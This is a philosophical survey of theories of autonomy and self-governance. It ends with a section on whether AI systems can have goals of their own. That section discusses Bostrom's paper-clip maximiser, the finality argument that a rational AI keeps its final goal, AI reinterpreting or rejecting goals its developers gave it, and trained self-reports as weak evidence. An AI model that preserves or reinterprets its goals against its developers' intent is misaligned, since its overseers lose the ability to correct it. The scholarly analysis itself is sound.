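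I would not say that Othello refutes every version of the account, because that depends on how much "self-governing" requires. He governs himself enough for others to hold him responsible, but Wolf would dispute that he governs himself in any fuller sense. Knutzen, who favours accounts like Wolf's, adds that rival accounts treat facts and values differently for no good reason. If patients are less autonomous in swallowing a pill when they cannot understand what it contains, the same should be true when they cannot understand why their health matters.

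John Christman and Alfred Mele require a capacity for reasoning instead. A self-governing agent can evaluate and adjust her motives in light of everything else she believes and wants, even if her beliefs are false and her values poor. For Christman, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Mele requires that she be able to examine her desires critically and change them as a result.

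Either test may exclude the cult member if his training took away his ability to question his beliefs. But cleverer indoctrination could bias his conclusions while leaving that ability intact. To exclude this case too, the accounts have to distinguish the agent's own reasoning from reasoning that others have taken over. Buss and Westlund observe that this distinction is very difficult to draw without relying on the idea of self-governance, which the accounts were meant to explain.

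### Other people, and causes in general

On relational accounts, autonomy requires self-respect and self-trust. A woman whose family has always told her that her opinions are worthless may reason well and still defer to everyone, because she gives her own conclusions no weight. On these accounts, she reasons from a point of view that is not fully her own.

*Perpetual Openness* (Evanston, 2023) separates two claims about autonomy that are both called "relational". The causal claim, which hardly anyone would deny, is that people need certain relationships to develop the abilities that autonomy requires. The constitutive claim is that being autonomous partly consists in standing in the right relations to others. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that nobody in a position of subservience is autonomous. This would apply even to a contented servant who had thought the matter through.

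Garnett makes autonomy social in a different way, by dropping the search for a ruling part of the person. He notes that a self-adhesive envelope has no self and sticks to itself whichever part carries the glue. Similarly, "self-rule" means only that ruler and ruled are the same thing, which gives no reason to insist that one special part of a person must do the ruling. He proposes that an agent is self-ruled if and only if no other agent rules her.

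The envelope example shows that the word "self-rule" cannot settle the question. But Frankfurt argued from the unwilling addict's sense that his craving works against him, not from the word. Garnett can accept that the addict is estranged from his craving and that this matters a good deal, perhaps for his responsibility. He denies only that the estrangement takes away the addict's self-rule.

Incompatibilists think all these accounts omit a condition for autonomy. If events beyond a person's control determine her motives, they argue, she does not govern herself, however well those motives fit her values or survive her scrutiny. They see brainwashing as only a vivid instance of what happens to everyone in a deterministic world. Robert Kane describes the missing condition as the power to be the ultimate producer of one's own ends.

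Removing the outside causes doesn't obviously supply that power. If nothing earlier determines a woman's attitude to her craving, it is unclear how *she* determines it. Some incompatibilists reply that agents can cause things in a way that does not reduce to one event causing another. Buss and Westlund report that most philosophers find this too obscure to accept.

### Where the verdicts differ

On nearly every account, the unwilling addict does not govern himself, though the reasons differ. For Frankfurt, he acts on a desire he does not want to act on, while for Watson, he acts against his own judgment. On reasons-responsive accounts, he sees the reasons to stop but cannot act on them. Mele would add that he cannot change the craving by reflecting on it. An incompatibilist attributes his lack of self-governance to the chain of causes behind the craving. But on Garnett's view, taken literally,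 the addict governs himself unless someone, such as a dealer, is using the craving to rule him.

Buss and Westlund are dissatisfied even with the majority's verdict. Frankfurt describes a person who has lost control of his will as a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. That description suits someone with Tourette's syndrome, whose outbursts are not voluntary. But an addict acts deliberately when he finds a dealer, haggles and waits until nobody is looking. An account of his failure therefore has to explain how someone can act without governing himself.

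The accounts disagree more sharply about the willing addict. Coherentists count him as self-governing, though on Watson's version he must be willing to defend the addiction in a cool moment as part of a good life, not just be delighted with it. Reasons-responsive accounts seem to exclude him, because he would take the drug whatever reasons there were to stop. Frankfurt could reply that the man's approval also makes the craving effective, and that the approval might respond to reasons even though the craving does not.

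Christman and Mele also disagree about the willing addict. He cannot alter his craving, so he fails Mele's test, but he may pass Christman's if he would not mind how he acquired it. If somebody addicted him on purpose, Frankfurt says that he and that person may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Christman would ask how the addict would react if he found out. An incompatibilist sees no important difference between the willing and the unwilling addict if outside causes determined both cravings.

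Frankfurt says the wanton lacks free will "by default", because it has no preference about its will that could be frustrated. Watson reaches a similar conclusion about animals, which he thinks have appetites but no values. The two could disagree about a creature that ranks actions by their worth but never considers its own desires, which Frankfurt would have to call a wanton and Watson could call a free agent. Watson would probably expect such creatures to be rare, because a reason to do something is also a reason to want the desire to do it to prevail.

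Weakness of will is a harder case for coherentists. Suppose a man judges that he should leave a party after two drinks but stays for a third. His motives have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, since he acts against both his judgment and the desire he sides with. The only difference is that he could have done otherwise. Watson concedes in a footnote that his distinction cannot by itself separate weakness from compulsion. Frankfurt says that a will is free when its owner is *free* to have the will he wants, which may count the drinker's will as free. But he also argues that the unwilling addict's will is unfree because it is not the will the addict wants, and by that test the drinker's will is unfree too.

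Reasons-responsive accounts do better because they are based on what the man was capable of. He could have acted on his reasons for leaving but did not. Buss and Westlund also think that he governs himself, at least minimally, because he authorised the third drink while believing he had better reason to refuse it, and is accountable for it. If they are right, people can govern themselves even when their attitudes conflict.

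Philosophers disagree about whether the drinker is autonomous in any fuller sense. Fischer, whom Evanston discusses, thinks that a weak-willed act is not autonomous because it goes against what the agent thinks is best. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, writing about moral responsibility, hold that such an act may express the whole person better than the agent's judgment does. The drinker might be a sociable man who got his resolution from a magazine article, and then having the third drink would be more in character than going home.

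### Governing from the self and governing the self

Evanston thinks "self-governance" covers two things. A person governs *from* the self when her actions come from the desires, values and cares that make her who she is. She governs the self when she decides what those desires, values and cares will be.

Frankfurt's later work is her clearest example of governing from the self. He came to believe that what a person cannot help caring about makes up their essential nature, and that they are autonomous when their will derives from it, regardless of how they came to care. In David Shoemaker's similar theory, people use reflection to find out what they already care about.

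To show what this leaves out, Evanston describes a student in a patriarchal society who decides, after real reflection, to leave college as soon as she finds a suitable husband. She endorses the decision, and once she acts on it, her feelings and habits may come to support it. She is governing from the self. But the norms she reflected with, including her ideas of what women are suited to and what makes them valuable, came from the society around her, and she has never examined them. Evanston objects to how the student reached her decision, not to marriage. Another woman could govern herself in making the same choice.

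Evanston thinks that parents mould their children but also teach them to control themselves and to reflect. But parents usually supply the standards that the children reflect with, and a person's inborn temperament is no more her own doing than her upbringing is. Adding layers to a controller likewise left unexplained where the top layer gets its target.

It is unclear how anyone could govern the self in this sense, because people who decide what to value must decide on some basis, and at first they have only the values they were given. Evanston grants that governing the self may turn out to be a special case of governing from the self. Her solution, which she calls perpetual openness, is to stay open to feedback about how one has passively accepted who one is, and to treat "Who will I be?" as a question with better and worse answers. This avoids the need for a blank starting point, but it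 makes self-governance a task that nobody finishes. Unlike Frankfurt's account, it also assumes an objective standard for good answers.

Evanston calls governing the self the fullest kind of autonomy and suspects it may be rare. She does not want rights to depend on it. In one of her examples, a young man brought up in a small community of Jehovah's Witnesses refuses a blood transfusion after a car crash. He may never have had the resources to consider living differently, but he has the ordinary adult ability to make his own decisions, so his doctors must respect his refusal.

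The table sets out what each account puts in charge, and of what.

| Account | What governs | What is governed |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires (Frankfurt) | The agent's preference about which desire should move her | Her first-order desires |
| Values (Watson) | Her judgments of what is worth doing | Whatever moves her to act, including appetites, passions and ingrained aversions |
| Plans (Bratman) | Her long-term plans | Her motives at a given moment |
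| Responsiveness to reasons (Wolf; Fischer and Ravizza) | Her ability to recognise reasons and act on them | Her motives and the processes that produce them |
| Reasoning (Christman; Mele) | Her reasoning from what else she believes and wants | Her motives, which she can reject or revise |
| Self-respect and self-trust (relational accounts) | A point of view that reflects respect for and trust in herself | Her choice of ends and her reasoning about them |
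| No rule by others (Garnett) | No particular part of her, provided that no other agent rules her | The whole person |
| Incompatibilist accounts (Kane) | The agent as a source that outside causes do not determine | Her motives and choices |
| Governing the self (Evanston) | Her continuing decision about who to be | Her desires, values and cares |

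## Whether an artificial agent can have goals of its own

Antsaklis's definition of autonomy takes a machine's goals as given, and most accounts of self-governance start with a person who already has desires and values to sort out. Researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate systems with some features of living things, have looked for an idea of autonomy between these two, but Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition in that field or in the cognitive sciences. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two ends of the range weak and strong autonomy, and counts a system as strongly autonomous only if it can set and revise its own goals and values.

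### Boden's three aspects of control

*Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) begins with two conflicting intuitions. The first is that an agent lacks autonomy when its surroundings determine what it does. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, described an ant's erratic path as a series of simple reactions to obstacles, so the terrain seems to steer the ant. The second is that an agent following a plan stored inside it is controlled by whoever wrote the plan. Some robot builders of the early 1990s took this second view and called their insect-like machines autonomous because no such plan directed them.

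Boden reconciled the two views with three dimensions of autonomy, which Wheeler later borrowed: how far the agent's own history shapes its responses, how far it generates its own control mechanisms, and how far it can reflect on and modify them. Simon's ant has little autonomy because its responses depend almost entirely on its immediate surroundings. A robot that executes a programmer's plan also has little, because it did not generate the plan itself.

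Boden's examples of self-generation are cases where nobody planned the result. Learning from experience is not enough, because a designer can plan in advance what an agent will learn. In one experiment, researchers gave simulated robots both eyes and whiskers and let the network controlling them evolve. When the task did not require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them, and the spare units were then used for the eyes. In another example, Karl Sims wrote software that made nineteen random changes to the rule behind a picture and displayed the results. He often could not explain why a rule had produced a particular image.

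But in both cases people decided what counted as success. The researchers chose the robots' task, and Sims or a visitor to his office picked the pictures that would "breed" the next generation. A system can therefore generate its own mechanisms while someone else sets the standard for selecting them.

This is why Wheeler also requires a life-plan. He allows that a distinctive learning history suggests a plan of the agent's own, and that reflective modification almost leads to an outlook the agent can revise. But a trading program could learn from its losses, develop strategies nobody foresaw, and rewrite them after reviewing its record. It would do well on all three of Boden's dimensions, but it would still make money for its owner because its owner wanted money.

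Yamada's design includes a "self modification function" that can change the system's goals by rebuilding the component that evaluates actions. But the system needs some basis for preferring one new set of standards to another. Yamada also supports the view that intelligence can arise from maximising a single measure of value, if that measure is appropriately designed. If so, the designer's measure guides every revision, and without any guide the system's goals would merely drift.

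### Goals that come from staying alive

Biological accounts start from how an agent maintains itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the organisation of living things. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network and mark it off from everything else. For example, a bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. Varela later proposed autonomy as a generalisation of autopoiesis that would also cover non-biological systems. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* connects this with self-rule, explaining that a system must produce its own identity before it can produce its own laws, because otherwise there is no self for the laws to belong to.

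The engineering definition lets an observer attribute to a bacterium any goal that it reliably achieves. On the biological account, what is good or bad for the bacterium doesn't depend on what an observer chooses to measure. Sugar is good for it because sugar feeds the processes that make up the bacterium, and poison is bad because it destroys them.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their model of an agent. They use three conditions that Xabier Barandiaran had earlier worked out with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde:

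- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- Normativity: this self-maintenance sets standards that the system can meet or fail to meet.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with the environment, and regulates them by those standards.

The conditions rule out some cases that could be mistaken for agency. Parkinson's tremors originate inside the patient, but they are not the patient's actions because they serve none of the patient's standards. A nurse's care does serve those standards, but the patient is not its source. Tomczyk adds hurricanes and candle flames, which maintain a pattern by exchanging energy with their surroundings, though nobody would call them agents. Di Paolo's further requirement of adaptivity helps exclude them, since an agent must be able to improve its situation when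 circumstances become unfavorable.

The philosopher Pim Haselager applied a similar idea to robots. He noticed that roboticists were asking how a machine performs tasks independently while philosophers were asking how an agent chooses its goals, and he proposed that both ask what makes a goal the system's own. His answer was the body and the continuing effort to keep it stable. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger, but staying charged matters mainly to its user, because a machine that runs out of power will work again once someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down for good.

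Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not autonomous agents. People have to maintain them, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the system, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it processes. A model's continued existence does not depend on answering well, and its developers choose the measure of error that training reduces. A model also waits for a prompt, but it falls only partly short of initiating its own activity, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Software that adds memory and tools extends this feedback. They compare a model without such software to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes.

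Of Barandiaran and Almendros's three conclusions, the one about prompting is the most likely to be overturned by engineering progress. They write that a model never realises its mistake unless prompted, but they also describe newer "reasoning" models with built-in planning and self-evaluation. Such a model can correct itself halfway through an answer. Working unaided for longer would not change the other two conclusions, because a model that ran alone for a month would still not be keeping itself in existence.

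Self-maintenance cannot explain every goal a person has. A hunger striker, for example, acts against it. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that people also sustain a second identity, made of habits and commitments, with its own standards. One of them identifies as a philosopher and therefore struggles to get the sentences right. This is plausible for people, but it weakens the case against machines, because if habits can constitute an identity, it is less obvious that an agent needs a metabolism. Tomczyk accepts that an autonomous system need not be biologically alive, but in the cases she studies, groups and combinations of people with devices, the living members make the whole autonomous.

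van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require neither life nor consciousness. In their model, an agent's actions and goals depend on its environment, on what it is able to do, and on its "accessible history", which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They too deny that current language models are agents, but they think that combining existing designs might produce one. By their standard a single-celled organism does not qualify either, because its reaction to light depends on its species and not on anything it has been through.

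A bacterium is the model agent on the biological account, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account excludes it. The biological account explains what is good or bad *for* a system, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask what an individual has come to pursue. A bacterium has goals of its own in the biological sense, but it cannot consider other goals or endorse the ones it has, as Frankfurt's account of free will would require.

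### The finality argument

Could an agent that already had a goal give itself a different one? In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Wolfhart Totschnig reports that most writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, think that a rational agent would not. He calls their reasoning the finality argument. It concerns an agent's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake and uses to judge its other goals:

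1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal, including the action of changing that goal.
2. Changing the final goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it, so only a higher-ranking goal could justify the change.
3. By definition, no goal ranks higher than the final goal.
4. A rational agent therefore never changes its final goal.

In Bostrom's example, an AI whose final goal is to produce paper clips expects to make a million of them and is considering whether to care about staples instead. If it switched, it might make only a thousand paper clips, by accident. It would be satisfied with its staples afterwards, but it has to decide beforehand, while its goal is still paper clips, and by that standard switching would mean 999,000 fewer.

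Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than humans without changing that goal, and eventually converts the whole universe into paper clips. Proponents of this reasoning also hope that if people could give such an AI the goal of serving humanity, it would serve humanity forever.

The argument doesn't quite show that an AI would never change its goal. Suppose a stationery company offers to make two million paper clips if the AI permanently adopts the goal of making staples, and the AI can rely on the offer. Switching would then serve its current goal of making paper clips, so it has a reason to switch without any higher goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions of this general kind. They add little to the case for self-governance, because the agent would give up its goal only as a means of achieving it.

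The argument also covers only changes that an agent decides to make. Damage or retraining could alter its goals without its agreement. People's goals often change without their agreement too. For example, someone who moves to the country for a year may gradually stop caring about promotion.

Totschnig considers two replies to the argument and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people do change their ultimate goals, as when a woman who has devoted herself to a political cause gives it up for her family. Defenders of the argument answer that she never had a truly final goal, only conflicting instincts and social influences. The second is that pursuing paper clips no matter what seems stupid, and the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that willingness to change goals may increase with intelligence. Bostrom responds that behavior humans see as obstinate may count as consistent for a machine.

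However, the defenders' answer about people limits their own argument. If a muddled agent can change its direction because it has no final goal, so can a muddled machine. Developers train a language model by adjusting a network until its outputs score well. They do not write a final goal into it, as they might with a chess program, and the model does not use the training measure when it answers a question. The finality argument can apply to the model only once someone has shown that it has a final goal.

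### Reinterpreting a goal

Totschnig mainly objects that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its beliefs. He thinks the agent's understanding of the world affects both what the goal means and whether the agent considers it valid.

He takes his example about meaning from the philosopher Steve Petersen. As the paper-clip AI uses up the planet, it will have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If it decides that the object doesn't, it will stop well before converting everything.

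Petersen suspected that a precise specification might avoid the problem, such as one for objects of a given alloy, shape and size within stated tolerances. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and a scientific revolution could change our understanding of any of these. He asks what we would do with an old instruction that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. We could take the instruction literally and find the task impossible, or work out what its writers would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Courts face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

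Defenders of the finality argument can say that the goal remains "maximise paper clips" throughout. Totschnig thinks this makes no practical difference, since nobody can predict how a superhuman learner will understand the phrase. He counts this reinterpretation as full autonomy, in which the agent determines for itself what its goal will actually be.

Reinterpreting a goal does not always change it. Suppose a woman asks her gardener to get rid of the pests, and he removes hedgehogs until he reads that they eat slugs. He now understands her goal better, but it is still the same goal. Her instruction may not settle whether a beautiful but greedy deer is a pest. If he decides by asking himself what she would want, he is still working to her standard. He adds something to the goal only if he decides by his own preferences.

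The paper-clip AI has the same options. It might treat its present understanding of "paper clip" as a belief about what its goal is, which it would want to correct if wrong. Or that understanding might be its goal, whatever the words mean to anyone else. In that case, by the finality argument, it has a reason to reject the new interpretation, because adopting it would lead to fewer of the objects the AI now wants. Petersen's example is a problem for people who hope to control an AI by choosing the right words. It is much weaker evidence of self-governance, because an agent that surprises its makers may only have misunderstood them.

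### Whether a discovery can make a goal invalid

Totschnig puts more weight on validity, and calls this part of his case incontrovertible. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, but Totschnig expects the AI to change its original goal whichever of four possible sources is correct: the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

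Ordinary goals lose their validity when people learn new facts. A man saving to buy his mother a house by the sea gives up the plan when he learns that she hates the sea. But the discovery has this effect only because he wanted to please her. If he had wanted her to live by the sea for its own sake, her dislike would have been only a practical difficulty.

An agent can also lose a goal, without applying any prior standard, by discovering that it is impossible to achieve. An alchemist who wants only to find the philosopher's stone has nothing left to pursue once he learns that it doesn't exist, but this discovery doesn't help him choose a new final goal. The paper-clip AI could not lose its goal this way, because paper clips are easy to make. It would have to discover that they were not *worth* making, which it could not do without some standard of worth.

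Totschnig would say that the AI must already have such a standard, because every goal depends on a value. If so, that value is the final goal in the relevant sense, and making paper clips is only a means to it. Defenders of the finality argument could then make the same argument about the value.

Totschnig's objection to Bostrom needs the further claim that an agent that recognises a value will be moved by it. Kant thought something like this about the moral law, and some philosophers who believe in objective values agree. Bostrom does not expect it of machines. A historian can explain why pilgrims venerate a saint's bones without wanting to venerate them, and an AI might understand human values in the same detached way. Totschnig's objection is weakest if values come from the agent's own will, because the agent in Bostrom's example wants to make paper clips.

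Totschnig casts doubt on the idea that every intelligent agent must have a final goal that nothing it learns can change, but he does not refute the finality argument for agents that are built that way. He wrote in 2020 that existing systems had narrow models of the world that stayed fixed as they operated, whereas general systems would have broad models that changed. Large language models now have a very broad model of the world, including a good deal of moral philosophy, but their networks still do not usually change while they operate.

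### Values that training installed

Suppose a company trains an AI model to be helpful and to approve of being helpful. When asked whether it would prefer other values, the model thinks it over and says no. If endorsing a motive is what makes it one's own, then the model's motive to be helpful seems to be its own, assuming it has motives at all, even though the company produced both the motive and the endorsement.

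Alfred Mele described a human version of this problem in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Although the two now have the same values, Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in living by them, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

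In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom argued from cases of manipulation to the more general conclusion that no one in a deterministic world is responsible for their actions. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman for selfish reasons, endorses his motive and can respond to reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community train him to do so before he is old enough to resist. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth either.

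Pereboom's series of cases is about moral responsibility, but it also creates a dilemma about ownership of values. Children do not choose their first language, religion or manners, and they usually grow up to endorse much of what their parents taught them. If an outside source makes a value someone else's, hardly anyone has values of their own. If it does not, being trained by a company does not by itself prevent a model from having its own values. Anyone who wants to treat models and people differently here has to find a relevant difference between training and upbringing.

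One possible difference is whether the process overrode values that the agent already had. The dean did this to Beth, but parents do not do it to a newborn, and a company does not do it to a network that starts with random settings. Mele's objection about bypassed abilities does not apply to the newborn or the network, since neither can yet evaluate anything. If a finished model had considered values and its developers replaced them overnight, the objection could apply, and the developers would be acting much more like the dean.

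The installer's intentions seem to matter less than one might expect. Beth's new values would be no more her own if a blow to the head had caused them, though nobody would have intended the change. Intention matters more on Garnett's account, where an agent is self-ruled unless another agent rules it. A company that can inspect a model's values and retrain the model whenever it dislikes them is much more plausibly a ruler than a blow to the head is.

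Training and upbringing also differ in how much of the agent they can shape. Parents compete with friends, teachers and books, and their child has hunger, fears and a temperament that the parents did not choose. A boy who hates the piano can resist his parents' plans long before he can argue with them. On the biological account, a language model has no such needs that could lead it to resist its training. But its developers do not determine its whole outlook. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model learns how to group things such as mothers, mice and forests from traces that people have left in texts. Most of those people were not trying to shape a machine, and they disagreed with one another about many things.

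An agent's history can't settle whether its goals are its own without some account of which influences are legitimate. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call an agent's conduct authentic when it relates back to what the agent has learned and is not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influences. Beth's new conduct also relates back to something that happened to her, so the definition excludes it only if that influence counts as manipulative or distorting. One reasonable test is whether the process left the agent able to examine the value and give it up. A training method could in principle pass this test, which even good parents sometimes fail.

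A model's statement that it endorses its values is poor evidence either way if training rewarded the statement, because the model would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Christman's test is whether an agent would reject a desire after reflecting on how it arose, and it has the same problem, since a company could train that answer too. It would be more informative if a model rejected one of its trained values for reasons that nobody had trained it to give, and held to those reasons under questioning. Even then, a fault in the training might explain the rejection, and the model would still have learned the standards it used to judge the value.

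## The regress of endorsement in theories of the will

A person who judges whether a motive is her own by asking whether she approves of it can also ask whether the approval is her own. Suppose a violinist wants to practise six hours a day, and wants that desire, rather than her wish to go swimming, to decide how she spends the summer. On Frankfurt's original account, practising is what she herself wants. Then she realises that this second-order desire, her ambition to be a driven person, came from her mother and that she has always resented it. If the second-order desire isn't really hers, it is hard to see how it could make the desire to practise hers.

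A third-order desire might settle the matter, but Clara can ask the same question about it. Watson raised this objection against Frankfurt in 1975. It has the same structure as the regress of supervisors, but it concerns what makes a motive someone's own, not whether a mechanism could do all the checking or whether anyone can put herself under an obligation.

The argument has four premises:

1. A motive is an agent's own only if one of her attitudes makes it her own by endorsing it.
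2. An attitude can do this only if it is also her own, and it becomes her own in the same way.
3. No attitude endorses itself.
4. The chain of endorsements neither circles back nor goes on for ever.

It follows that no motive is ever an agent's own. If one were, premises 1 and 2 would require an endorsement of it, then an endorsement of that endorsement, and so on. By premise 3, the chain cannot stop at an attitude that endorses itself, and premise 4 excludes the only ways it could continue.

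Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, so the dispute is over which premise to give up. Each has some support. Premise 1 fits the unwilling addict's sense that his craving is not really his, and Clara's resentment supports premise 2. Premise 3 is plausible because attitudes are usually about something other than themselves. Premise 4 is plausible because a hypnotist could install two attitudes at once that endorse each other, and neither would seem to make the other the agent's own.

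An endless chain of endorsements looks impossible for a finite mind. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, considers accepting one anyway, on the model of Peter Klein's view that the reasons for a belief can go on for ever. He rejects the idea because a person who kept seeking endorsement at higher levels would lose her sense of what she wants. His objection does not apply to the weaker claim that a person *would* approve at every level if she asked herself, but a hypnotist could give her that disposition too.

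### Checking a sum

In 1971, Frankfurt first answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire, and that her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied that this was merely an arbitrary refusal to ask the next question. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been obscure but denied that stopping had to be arbitrary. He relied on a comparison with arithmetic, which Peeters recounts.

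Suppose a treasurer adds up a column of figures, gets 412, and gets 412 again when he checks. He could keep checking, but he stops because his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one. Frankfurt argues that a person can likewise stop evaluating her desires once she finds no conflict or doubt and expects none. Her decision at that point makes the desire fully her own, so her endorsement needs no further endorsement, and premise 2 is false.

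The comparison shows that a person can have a good reason to stop an endless series of checks, but it does much less to explain what makes a desire her own. The treasurer's column has a correct total whatever he decides, and agreement between his results is evidence that he has found it. Frankfurt, however, holds that a person's decision helps to constitute what she really wants. If so, Clara had no correct answer to find in her earlier checks. If she did have one to find, because certain desires were already hers, then her decision is not what makes those desires hers.

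Checks can also agree because they share a fault. A calculator with a bad key gives the same wrong total every time. Likewise, if Clara's mother shaped all of Clara's standards, Clara would favour practising every time she checked.

Anderson, in *Disputing Autonomy* (2008), distinguishes theories like Frankfurt's, which answer the regress by appealing to the structure of a person's attitudes, from the procedural theories of Gerald Dworkin, Christman and Mele. A procedural theorist can also deny premise 2 by holding that an endorsement has authority if the agent reached it through the right kind of reflection. But, as with the cult member, it is hard to say which kind of reflection is right without presupposing self-governance. Anderson thinks autonomy is a practical matter of how people claim it for themselves and dispute it in others, and that both groups are wrong to treat it as a metaphysical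 one.

### Satisfaction

A decision is something a person does, so one can ask whether she stands behind it. Frankfurt acknowledged this in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) and proposed that an endorsement is the agent's own if she is satisfied with it. Peeters quotes Frankfurt's definition of satisfaction, a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition".

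On this definition, Clara does not have to approve of her ambition or believe anything about it. She only has to lack any inclination to change it. Frankfurt's explicit reason was that if satisfaction required a further attitude, a person would have to be satisfied with that attitude as well, and the regress would start again. The definition does stop the regress, because the absence of an inclination needs no endorsement.

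However, there can be bad reasons why someone has no inclination to change. David Velleman, whom Peeters quotes, objected that a depressed person may be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense because the depression has drained his will. Peeters adds boredom, laziness and resignation. If a sedative prescribed by Clara's doctor removed her resentment of her ambition, along with any wish to be different, the ambition would become hers by Frankfurt's definition, even though she had done nothing but take a pill.

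*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) defines Frankfurtian satisfaction slightly differently, as having no still higher-order *aversion* to the desire. This definition might help with some of these cases. A depressed man who hates his condition but has no impulse to change it is satisfied if satisfaction means having no inclination to change, but not if it means having no aversion. Clara under sedation counts as satisfied on both definitions.

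Frankfurt anticipated part of the objection. He said that the absence must not be "wantonly unselfconscious" and so must come from some reflection on one's condition. Peeters asks how an absence can be reflective when Frankfurt had earlier explained reflection by higher-order attitudes. Perhaps Clara considers her ambition, understands how she came by it, and for that reason has no wish to change it. This account is much more attractive, but the ambition now counts as hers because of her considered judgment. The regress resumes if that judgment must also be hers, and if it need not be, the doctor could have supplied it instead of the sedative.

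*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who look for normative foundations in Frankfurt's work often miss his aim, which was to explain how people avoid passivity in what they care about. If that was his aim, his account fails to achieve it, because a sedative can meet the account's conditions.

Frankfurt's later theory, in which autonomy depends on what a person cannot help caring about, has its own regress. Neither a father who cannot bring himself to abandon his children nor a man too frightened to board an aeroplane can do otherwise, but only the father seems to act from his own nature. According to Frankfurt, the difference is that the father endorses the motive that constrains him. But if the father could withdraw his endorsement, the constraint would not be essential to him, so Frankfurt also requires that he be unable to withdraw it. This inability must also be willing,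 or it would be just another compulsion. In a footnote in *Self to Self*, Velleman remarks that the father would presumably have to endorse this inability as well, and that this again threatens a regress. Frankfurt could say that the father is simply satisfied with it, but then the objection about passivity would return.

### Doing without endorsement

Watson rejects premise 1. On his account, a motive is a person's own when it agrees with her judgment of what is worth doing. Clara would ask whether music is worth spending the summer on. Her answer is a judgment about music, not an endorsement of a desire, so the regress of endorsements doesn't start.

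But people can feel as distant from their judgments as from their desires. Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mention a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing it. Her judgment is sincere and, as far as she can tell, correct. Yet some philosophers think she could act against it without acting against anything very deep about herself. If so, we can ask what makes a judgment the agent's own, just as we asked about second-order desires.

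Watson can reasonably answer that this woman's conception of a good life plainly includes bringing up her child, so the conflict is among her own values and no one else's judgment has been imposed on her. But because his free agent acts on her overall judgment, he has to say that she is freer if she gives up the child. That may be right, but it isn't obvious, and she herself sees it differently.

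Velleman suggests a different reason to doubt premise 1. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man loved his father and also violently hated him, but insisted that the hostile thoughts were foreign to him. On Freud's diagnosis, repressing the hatred made him ill because it kept the two emotions from mixing and modifying each other. Velleman observes that this repression resembles the cure Frankfurt recommends for a divided will, in which a person sides with one desire and casts out the other. In Velleman's view, the patient should instead have accepted the hatred as his own.

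Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who rejects a desire in his sense knows that he has it. Velleman had already granted this difference and doubted that conscious rejection would have been much healthier. Even if Velleman is right about health, "his own" might mean two things. The hatred was the Rat Man's own in the sense that it was part of his psychology, and he was wrong to deny it. Whether it was also his own in the sense that he would have been governing himself if he had acted on it is a separate question. Premise 1 is about this second sense, so the case does not refute it.

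Velleman also questions whether self-governance requires ownership at all. He describes a man who laughs at whatever he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for whatever he thinks he is supposed to care about. The motives this man displays are not genuine, and he doesn't admit to his real one, which is to meet other people's expectations. Velleman thinks the man's problem is inauthenticity, and that he has too much self-control rather than too little. If Velleman is right, the regress could threaten authenticity without threatening self-governance. A defender of premise 1 would answer that the man is a poor example of self-governance because he controls himself on behalf of other people.

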